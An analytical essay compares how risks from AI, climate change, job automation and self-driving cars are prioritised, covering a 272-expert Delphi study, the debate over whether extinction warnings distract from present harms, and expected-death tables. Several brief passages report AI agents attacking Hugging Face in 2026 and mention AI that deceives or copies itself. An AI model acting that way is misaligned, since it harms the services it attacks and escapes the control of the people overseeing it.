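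To divide a budget between risks, you need to know how much the money would reduce each one, and no grid of likelihood and impact shows that. Suppose £10 million would halve the chance of danger A but cut the chance of danger B by only 5%. Spending it on A would prevent 5 expected deaths and spending it on B about 2.5, so A is the better choice even though B has almost five times the expected loss.

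A high place on the grid doesn't guarantee a clear spending plan either. Severe space weather, in which eruptions from the sun can disrupt satellites and power supplies, has been on the register since 2011 and has a 5–25% likelihood. Yet the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found that the government had not decided how resilient the country should be or what level of protection its spending would buy, according to Professional Security's *Resilience to severe space weather*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Watchdog Urges Government to Embed Risk Management into Decision Making* reports that the auditors later found little evidence that risk specialists in government change major decisions.

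Adding loss of control over AI to the grid might therefore bring no extra funding to prepare for that risk. But hospitals, banks and local emergency services would have a public scenario to rehearse, and auditors could check the government's preparations against it.

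## The Delphi study: 272 experts rate present and catastrophic AI harms on one scale

The UK government assesses AI's gradual effects separately from sudden disasters. Alexander Saeri of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and his colleagues put both on one scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, including biased decisions, unemployment and AI-designed weapons. Assuming sensible precautions, the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and AI with dangerous capabilities a 12% chance. How close these estimates are depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe.

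### Three rounds of answers

A Delphi study collects experts' judgements over several rounds. The experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and later rounds can clear up disagreements that come from misreading a question. But agreement at the end doesn't prove the answers are accurate, because people may move towards the majority.

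Saeri and colleagues ran three survey rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce them ("pragmatic mitigations"). The survey didn't specify those efforts, so two experts who gave the same figure may have had different policies in mind.

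These levels have written definitions and probabilities, unlike the World Economic Forum's scores. An expert can also assign some probability to a small harm and some to an enormous one, whereas the UK register plots a single scenario for each risk.

The probability of catastrophe is a better figure to compare than mean severity, because averaging the levels loses much of that detail. Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity, counting negligible harm as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 99 people, which counts as "substantial" harm (3), and another is equally likely to kill nobody or more than a million. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the expected number of deaths is 99 for the first and more than 500,000 for the second. In the study, the five risks with the highest means score between 3.44 and 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe range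 from 12.8% to 21.5%.

### Five risks above 10%

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. The table shows the five that stayed above 10% with mitigations.

| Risk from AI | Business as usual | With mitigations | Experts claiming relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
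| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 34 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Roughly 11–19% | 11% | 66 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from criminals, from the system's own goals or from an accident. "Environmental harm" means harm caused by AI, mainly through the energy that data centres use and the materials in their hardware, so the 12% is not the chance of a climate catastrophe.

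The 17% for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* and warrants some caution, because the article wrongly names fraud as the experts' top concern. The range for inequality and unemployment is an inference. The largest reductions from mitigation were 8 to 10 percentage points, and the reduction for this risk was not among them, so its figure before mitigation was probably no higher than about 19%.

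Small differences between ratings are unreliable because each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For dangerous capabilities under business as usual, the 95% range was 16.9% to 26.4%. If answers about environmental harm varied as much, the range would be nearly twice as wide, because only 34 experts claimed to know about it. The two ratings also come from partly different people, who may have had different standards. The one-point gap between 12% and 11% is therefore too small to be meaningful.

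MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the 18 probabilities, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each risk had a 10% chance, treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% (1 − 0.9^18).

The Delphi study has no separate category for self-driving vehicles. One expert counted their crashes under "devaluation of human effort" and thought they would likely cause between 1 and 99 deaths by 2030. That would count as "substantial" harm on the study's scale, two levels below catastrophic.

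The three risks at 12% also fell to that figure by different amounts. Mitigation cut the estimate for dangerous capabilities by 44%, but the estimate for environmental harm by only 29%. These reductions would matter most to someone dividing a budget, but Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what the measures would cost or whether they would work. They point out that a risk with a higher starting estimate has more room to fall.

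### A million deaths or $100 billion

The survey's definitions covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, environmental damage and loss of privacy. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

Governments use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with money. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $132 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used this value for 2023.

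At that value, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $13.2 trillion, or 132 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. That threshold is equivalent to about 7,600 deaths. The two thresholds would match only if preventing a death were worth $100,000.

People in poorer countries can't afford to pay as much for safety, so a worldwide value would be lower. But even with a tenth of the American figure, the thresholds would still differ by a factor of 13. These values also come from small risks to individuals, and people might pay much more to prevent a disaster that killed a million at once.

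The supplementary files contain the full scale. The last column of the table shows each level's minimum financial loss divided by its minimum number of deaths.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied value of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | $100,000 |

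The mismatch is worst at the catastrophic level, which produced the headlines, and it was originally even larger. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic loss at $10 billion, which would have valued a death at $10,000. They raised the figure after a pilot test, partly because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap between levels, so a loss of $50 billion now fits none of them.

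The catastrophic level has no upper limit, like the top levels in the Forum's survey and the UK register, and it includes threats to humanity's existence. Eight billion deaths would be about a million times the 7,600 deaths equivalent to $100 billion.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not match in severity. For example, they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

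### How lost wages can count as a catastrophe

One panellist noted how easily unemployment could reach the top level. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each are out of work for a year, together they lose $100 billion. The panellist added that this could happen even if society as a whole flourishes.

The same layoffs would fall far short of the death threshold. Even if all the engineers were middle-aged, the layoffs would cause only about 10,000 to 15,000 extra deaths over twenty years at the Pennsylvania death rates. To cause a million deaths in that time, AI would have to displace roughly 65 to 100 million people.

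Even the job losses in Goldman Sachs's fairly calm forecast could pass the financial threshold. The forecast implies that AI will displace more than ten million American workers. If that happened by 2030 and each lost $10,000 in wages, their losses would total more than $100 billion.

The 11% estimate looks low if judged by that threshold alone. Many experts may have relied instead on the scale's wording, which describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse", even though $100 billion is only about 0.3% of annual US output. An expert who pictured a collapse would give a much lower probability than one who added up lost wages, and the two can't be told apart from the published average.

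Experts could also disagree about whether many small losses add up to a catastrophe. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", apparently dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. An expert who reasons this way should put the chance of catastrophe near 100%. If a fifth of a panel answered 100% for this reason and the rest answered 1.5%, the average would be about 21%, even though most of the panel thought a catastrophe very unlikely. The published averages for some risks may partly reflect such a split.

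The baseline for comparison was also unclear. Criminals ran scams before they had AI, so only the additional losses can be attributed to it. Another panellist asked how to count an inaccurate formula for kidney function that causes some patients to miss out on transplants. It does harm compared with an expensive blood test, but perhaps not if those patients would never have received the test.

Environmental harm can pass the financial threshold in a similar way. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage. If AI's data centres added 100 million tonnes a year for five years, the damage would be $100 billion. Most of it would come after 2030, and the scale has no rule on whether to count it. PPC Land cites the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030, so large emissions are plausible. Data centres seem much less likely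 to cause "continental-scale devastation", the scale's definition of catastrophic environmental damage, within five years.

Climate change as a whole would already reach the top level on this scale. Heat deaths attributed to warming reach a million in under three years, before subtracting the cold deaths it prevents. The potential income workers lost to heat in 2025 was more than ten times the financial threshold. The 12% for AI's environmental harm is a forecast, while these climate losses are already happening.

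### Why the tournament's figures are so much lower

The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 to 2,000 times as high as the 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2030. However, Saeri and colleagues note that those forecasts, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, were for an AI catastrophe that kills about 800 million people.

Someone could agree with both figures because the tournament's death threshold was 800 times as high as the Delphi study's, and a financial loss alone could not meet it. The tournament figures are also medians, while the Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. Nobody can tell how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question.

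Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. This is weak support, because any estimate from about 2% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 21.5%. The Metaculus question's threshold for deaths is also a thousand times lower than the study's, and its threshold for financial loss is twice as high.

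Differences between the people probably also explain part of the gap. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the experts' probabilities less reliable. Some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people invited directly or nominated by other participants, 163 completed the survey. As in other surveys of AI risk, people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part.

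About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. They gave their last answers in November 2025, eight months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so they may see the danger differently now.

Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, citing American guidelines on dam safety. But a dam regulator considers one specific failure and the people living below the dam. The Delphi experts may have had anything from lost wages to human extinction in mind, so the same percentage doesn't justify the same response. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, makes a more modest claim that the evidence supports much better. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, he says the results show what experts consider worth attention now, and that the researchers aren't saying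 these harms will definitely happen.

### What worries the experts most

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts which of the 24 risks concerned them most over the next five years. Each expert could choose up to three, this time from the whole list, whatever their specialism.

| Risk from AI | Experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
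| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

"Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer agree on basic facts because AI feeds each of them different misinformation. If every expert had chosen three risks at random, an average of 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Only about twice that share chose the most popular one, so the panel was far from agreeing on a single priority.

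Some risks ranked very differently on the two lists. People relying too much on AI, or using it unsafely, ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th by severity. This may be partly because specialists rated the severity of each risk, while the whole panel chose the top concerns. News coverage could also have influenced people choosing outside their own field.

The experts may also have cared about things the severity scale leaves out. One expert said they considered privacy breaches highly probable but did not choose them because governments and companies could probably reduce them soon. That expert chose overreliance instead because, in their view, it grows unnoticed and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. The five-year severity scale does not measure reversibility separately, so a slow harm like this can rank low even if the best time to prevent it is now.

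## Whether concern for one risk takes attention from another

Each expert in the Delphi study could name only three top concerns, so choosing one risk meant leaving out another. Governments, newspapers and charities have similar limits. Critics of warnings about human extinction say the warnings use up attention and money needed to address climate change or the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions. Researchers have tested only part of this causal claim.

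### The dispute since 2023

Soon after leaving Google in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton called climate change a huge risk but said AI "might end up being more urgent", according to Fortune (2023). PetaPixel's *Expert Says AI May Pose More Urgent Threat Than Climate Change* reports his reason, which is that people know they can deal with climate change by no longer burning carbon, but it isn't clear what they should do about AI.

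That October, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023) reports that he suggested oversight could start with a body like the IPCC. According to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023), he did not think the AI systems of the time were dangerous, but he thought the next few generations might be. He argued that countries had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI.

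Between the two interviews, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that people misusing AI would probably do comparable harm much sooner than an AI system acting alone. They noted that the statement left out climate change, and argued that governments could start reducing AI's present harms without waiting for a scientific advance.

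*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, argued that extinction caused by a superintelligent AI was extremely unlikely. Such a system would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and people could intervene at many points before then. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) put more weight on timing, accepting that the danger would eventually need attention but judging that AI with general intelligence was still a long way off.

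Chatonsky (2026), a company director who invests in AI firms, makes the opposite complaint in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, contrasting the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on limiting climate change with a few underfunded institutes working on AI safety.

| Argument | Main criterion | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI may be more urgent than climate change | Timing | Slow progress in AI, or a known way to control it |
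| Hassabis: start now, because the response to climate change came too late | Timing | Safeguards that people can build quickly |
| Lazar and colleagues: present harms and misuse come first | Timing and probability | AI systems doing serious harm that nobody intended |
| Richards and colleagues: extinction is too unlikely to be a global priority | Probability | AI that can maintain itself without people |
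| Brookings: general intelligence is too distant | Timing | AI doing much of the work of AI research |
| Chatonsky: AI gets too little compared with climate change | Severity | A reliable limit on the harm AI could do |

Events have weakened two of these arguments. In July 2025, the Brookings commentary found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. By February 2026, according to Chatonsky, OpenAI was reporting that one of its models had helped debug its own training. The attack on Hugging Face that July also showed that AI agents can do harm nobody asked for, although people had made the attack easier. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* points out that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its standard safeguards and that the test environment was poorly secured.

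The argument from probability has held up better, because those agents still depended on computers and power stations that people run. But it applies only to extinction. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example if someone connected a faulty system to nuclear weapons. The dispute is therefore partly about how severe a danger must be to deserve priority.

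### How the positions have moved

The complaint about distraction returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Mollick agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse, but he also wanted governments to encourage firms to use AI to help workers rather than replace them.

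Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, now thinks it is reasonable to believe that governments drastically underinvest in protection against AI risks. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay he co-wrote in 2026, still rejects the case for existential risk but takes seriously the possibility that AI agents could disable much of the internet.

Hinton has also warned of nearer dangers. In November 2026 he predicted an AI "Chernobyl" within about a year, such as a worldwide power cut or a hack that stops payments for a week, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026). He thinks people would recover and most world leaders would finally pay attention. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports that he also lists mass unemployment among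 the results of managing AI badly. Hinton and Narayanan still disagree about extinction, but both could support spending on a more resilient power grid.

Some critics also question the motives behind the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Large companies could benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But a warning can be true or false whatever the motive behind it, so motives don't settle how likely the danger is or whether the warnings distract people from other risks.

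### The Zurich experiments

In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about AI's present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

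Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

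The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would appear significant by chance.

| Rating | Month and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
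|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

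If the headlines distracted people, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. Five of the six ratings rose, mostly by amounts that could be chance. The sixth fell by 0.42 points in May, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. That fall did not recur in June, when the 95% confidence interval for the change, calculated from the uncorrected P value, ran from about −0.2 to +0.4 points. A small fall is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely. The two studies also differed in that participants in May rated one statement of each kind, while those in June rated them all.

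Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the two about equal in impact, which is odd because existential harms could include extinction. A ten-point scale, like the Forum's seven-point scale, may be too short to show the difference.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. But readers can rate every danger highly, whereas a government that spends money on one has less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. The experiments' main results also compare AI's risks only with one another, so they don't show whether worry about AI reduces worry about the climate.

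### Money, laws and headlines

There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Supporters of the argument claim that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate and draws lawmakers' attention to future systems, and that present harms are neglected as a result.

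Swoboda and colleagues found little proof that one step causes the next. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Richer companies could also spend more on present harms. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The paper's criticism is still fair, but a lack of proof doesn't rule out distraction.

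Some charitable funding for work on present harms increased after the 2023 warnings about extinction from AI. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount almost quadrupled. Nobody knows whether the 2023 grant would have been larger without the warnings, and a few grants can't represent all research funding.

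The record on policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous AI systems. But at the British government's AI summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risks were related to existential risk. The House of Lords then sided with the critics, warning that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Brookings notes that governments had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of 2025. Any distraction in those years seems to have been brief, but the events of 2026 have revived the subject, and nobody has measured the effect on legislation.

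The critics' best example is news coverage. Narayanan writes that the AI agents' attacks in the summer of 2026, a documented incident, got only a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation and prediction got far more. But Narayanan also notes that hacks are in the news every day and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people, so it might have received little coverage anyway.

AI has probably not displaced climate change in the public's mind. Gallup polls cited in the same essay found that only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue. Even if all of them would otherwise have named climate change, its share would be about half a percentage point higher. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not mobilised the public for long, and that people became more concerned when they read about nearer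 harms such as lost jobs. Ministers and foundations may respond differently, since a small group of experts can influence them without changing public opinion.

Funding for present harms can also rise while its share of the budget falls. Suppose a government spends its whole AI budget of £100 million a year on present harms, and warnings about extinction persuade it to raise that budget to £150 million. If 30% of the new budget goes to preventing extinction, £105 million is left for present harms, which is more than before, but if 40% does, only £90 million is left. If the extra £50 million comes from flood defences, people exposed to climate change lose out even when nobody working on AI does.

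### Shared causes and shared remedies

Several researchers reject the choice between present and future risks from AI. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, proposed that people focused on present AI and those focused on future AI work together to make all AI benefit society. They could encourage AI researchers to care about AI's social effects, and support technical work and policies that improve both present and future systems. He expected that emphasising present AI would often work better, because more researchers and policymakers were interested in it.

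Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: whether the AI exists yet, how soon and for how long it affects people, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they could be. A hiring program in use today might shape careers for decades, so calling its risk "near-term" describes when the technology exists but not how long the harm lasts. Separating the questions lets people who disagree about probability find out whether they agree about severity or timing.

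Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023) wanted people to separate the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. They warned that the quarrel could otherwise leave both kinds of risk unmanaged.

Present harms might even make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's social and political effects can worsen other threats to humanity. For example, if false information made people refuse a vaccine, a pandemic would be harder to stop. The paper does not estimate the size of these effects. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk tends to strengthen concern about others, and cites the Zurich experiments in support.

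Remedies that address more than one risk save resources, but regulators still have to choose between risks. If a regulator has 100 days a year for testing AI systems, and 60 days of tests can detect both bias and dangerous abilities, it still has to divide the other 40 between the two. Richards and colleagues add that parliaments can pass only a limited number of laws a year and that some remedies conflict. Banning companies from publishing their models might keep dangerous systems from people who would misuse them, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check the models for bias and for small firms to compete.

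Climate change and AI share fewer remedies than the various risks from AI share with each other. Insulating houses, for example, does not help control an AI agent. A reliable power grid would help in both a heatwave and a cyber attack, but most work on climate change and AI needs separate funding and experts.

Even so, some researchers might have to reconsider their plans. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* asks whether climate scientists should change the balance between short and long projects, because AI may transform research, or do serious harm, before many climate effects arrive. It recommends no single answer. Dropping a long project would be a mistake if AI developed slowly, since some climate records take decades to collect and nobody can fill in missing years later.

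### Why the largest risk need not come first

It can be better to spend the next pound on a smaller danger if the money would reduce harm more there. People usually fund the most effective measures first, so further money tends to achieve less on a danger that has already received a lot.

| Spending on each danger | Deaths prevented, large danger | Deaths prevented, small danger |
|---|---|---|
| First £10 million | 40 | 15 |
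| Second £10 million | 20 | 8 |
| Third £10 million | 10 | 4 |
| Fourth £10 million | 5 | 2 |

If the large danger already gets £30 million and the small one gets nothing, the next £10 million would prevent 5 deaths from the large danger or 15 from the small one. The £10 million after that should also go to the small danger, where it would prevent 8 deaths instead of 5. After that, the large danger comes first again. This may be why the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament favoured AI when dividing a small extra sum but nuclear risk when dividing a whole budget.

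Chatonsky's comparison of spending is relevant, but it doesn't show that additional money should go to AI safety. Climate spending is large and far exceeds spending on AI safety, but governments still have power stations to replace and houses to protect from heat, and they know roughly what these measures achieve. As Chatonsky acknowledges, nobody has a reliable way to verify that a highly capable AI system will do what people intend.

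Hinton and his critics drew different conclusions from that ignorance. Hinton wanted a lot of resources to go into finding a remedy, while Lazar and colleagues preferred to work on harms that people already know how to reduce. Both can be right about part of a budget, since a few extra research teams could be very valuable in a small field, but there might not be enough good projects to use a sudden increase to billions.

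Governments can underfund the remedy for a severe risk even when that remedy is known and cheap. Narayanan's essay cites a 2019 report that warned of a pandemic killing 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. For 8 billion people, that would be $8 billion to $16 billion a year. If such a pandemic had a 1% chance of happening each year and preparation halved the deaths, preparing would prevent an average of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths a year, at $20,000 to $64,000 each. The 1% and the halving are assumptions, but even if the benefit were ten times smaller, each death prevented would cost far less than the $13.2 million the US Department of Transportation is willing to pay to prevent one. Even after Covid-19, governments have funded only a fraction of the preparation needed.

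A cheap measure can also be worth taking against a small risk. Self-driving vehicles kill very few people today, but requiring every operator to report its monthly mileage, as the American insurers' institute has asked, would cost little. Regulators could then spot a dangerous fleet before it grew, without taking money from climate or AI safety programmes.

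## The four risks compared under different rules

Governments and charities need a rough idea of how much harm each risk does to work out what their next pound would achieve. The table compares the estimates. Climate change has two rows because its present harms are far better documented than its possible severe outcomes. Entries marked "judgement" are based on opinion rather than measurement.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Onset | Reversibility | Evidence |
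|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 34–90% chance of at least one death a year in crashes with Waymo's cars | 0.4–2.3 expected deaths a year, probably no more than human drivers would cause | Now | Deaths are permanent, but a fleet can stop within a day | Good for injuries, weak for deaths |
| Job automation | AI has probably reduced some junior hiring (judgement); no estimate for mass unemployment | 10,000–15,000 extra deaths over 20 years per million middle-aged workers displaced | Possibly since 2022 | Many careers recover; lost training posts are slow to return | Good on employment, weak on its cause |
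| Climate change, present harms | Almost certain | 250,000–573,000 deaths a year, before subtracting cold deaths avoided | Now | Warming lasts for centuries, but protection can reduce deaths | Good for heat, weak for hunger and disease |
| Climate change, severe end | Above 4°C: below 1% (judgement) | 83 million deaths by 2100 at 4.1°C; billions are speculation | Mostly after 2050 | Lost ice sheets and species would not return within a lifetime | Good on physics, very weak on social collapse |
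| Advanced AI | 0.88–2% by 2050 and 2.4–5% by 2100 for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity (judgement) | At least 820 million deaths | Unknown; median forecasts for AGI are 2047 and 2050 (judgement) | Extinction is permanent | Forecasts only |

The four risks could be ranked under five rules: by the harm each does now, its expected deaths, its expected deaths with later deaths discounted, its worst plausible case, or the time left to act.

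### Harm now and expected deaths

Climate change ranks first by present harm. Job automation ranks second, since AI may already be keeping some young Americans out of office jobs. Self-driving vehicles rank third if only crash victims are counted. If the lives they save are also counted, they probably do no net harm and rank last, below an AI catastrophe and severe warming, neither of which has killed anyone so far.

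Expected deaths take the future into account. The next table rests on these assumptions:

- Waymo keeps driving 208 million miles a year, with a death rate somewhere between the human rate and 82% below it.
- AI displaces ten million American workers over ten years, roughly as Goldman Sachs's forecast implies, and their death rates rise as much as those of laid-off men in Pennsylvania.
- Climate deaths stay between 250,000 a year, the World Health Organization's projection, and 573,000, which replaces its figure for heat with a newer one.
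- An AI catastrophe kills 820 million people, with the probabilities that superforecasters (the lower figures) and experts (the higher ones) gave in 2026. Those forecasts end in 2100, so the remaining 25 years repeat the average yearly risk from 2050 to 2100.

| Risk | 5 years | 25 years | 100 years | 100 years, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 2–12 | 10–58 | 40–230 | 13–73 |
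| Job automation | 14,000–26,000 | 92,000–148,000 | 96,000–154,000 | 66,000–107,000 |
| Climate change, present harms | 1.3–2.9 million | 6.3–14 million | 25–57 million | 7.9–18 million |
| Advanced AI | 0.8–2.5 million | 7.2–16 million | 26–53 million | 8.5–18 million |

Climate change and advanced AI rank far above self-driving vehicles and job automation in every column. Climate change looks slightly worse over five years and AI slightly worse over 25, but the ranges overlap so much that neither order is reliable.

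The estimate for job automation covers only the United States, and the world has about twenty times as many workers. If the same share of them lost their jobs, with the same effect on death rates, about 2 to 3 million would die over 25 years, which would still rank third. Measuring lost income instead of deaths doesn't move job automation up either. If each of the ten million Americans lost $125,000, as in the earlier example of a woman who takes a lower-paid job, the total would be $1.25 trillion. The Lancet Countdown estimates that workers lose nearly that much potential income to heat in a single year.

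The figures for AI are too low if some catastrophes would kill far more than a tenth of humanity. According to Hadshar, superforecasters in 2022 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the chance of any AI catastrophe, including extinction, at 2.13%. Counting extinction as 8.2 billion deaths and other catastrophes as 820 million raises the expected toll from 17 million to about 45 million. For the AI experts, the same correction raises it from 98 million to about 320 million. The climate figures may be too high, because they ignore the deaths from cold that warming prevents.

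The table has no row for severe climate change because nobody has established its probability. If warming of 4.1°C had a 1% chance of happening and would kill 83 million people, the expected deaths would be 830,000, some of which the present toll already includes. A 1% chance of a social collapse that killed a tenth of humanity would mean about ten times as many expected deaths.

The last column gives later deaths less weight. At a discount rate r, a death t years from now counts as 1/(1 + r)^t of a death today. At 3%, a death in 75 years counts as about a ninth of a death today. The totals for climate change and AI both fall by about two-thirds, because the deaths from each are spread over the whole century. Severe warming would lose more weight, since most of its harm would come after 2050. AI would rank higher for someone who thinks its danger is concentrated in the next ten years.

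### The worst case and the time left

Two published comparisons of worst cases reached opposite conclusions. In *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) considered eight threats, including asteroids, pandemics and robots. They concluded that perhaps no other problem scored as high as climate change on probability multiplied by magnitude. They put the chance of eventual warming above 6°C at about 10%. They called the chance of a robot takeover "very, very small" but did not estimate it.

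In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) instead used a colour scale based mainly on the probability of human extinction within 100 years. They rated AI red and global warming yellow, two levels lower. Each level covers a wide range of probabilities, partly because precise figures would be meaningless and partly because they often wouldn't change what people should do. An asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth calls for much the same response as one with a 25% chance.

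Later work suggests extreme warming is less likely than Wagner and Weitzman thought. Willis and colleagues put the chance of warming above 4°C at below 1%, but they gave no period, and Wagner and Weitzman's 6°C figure concerned the very long run. John Halstead's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023) notes that some studies assumed the remaining fossil fuels contain 5 or 10 trillion tonnes of carbon, while estimates of how much people could extract range from 1 to 3 trillion. Burning all of that would require significant improvements in coal mining, among other things.

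Other scientists think the worst cases have been studied too little. Borenstein (2022), in *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say*, reports that eleven of them asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, including the collapse of society and human extinction. More research could raise or lower the estimates, and limits on fossil fuels don't show how a society would cope with 3°C of warming.

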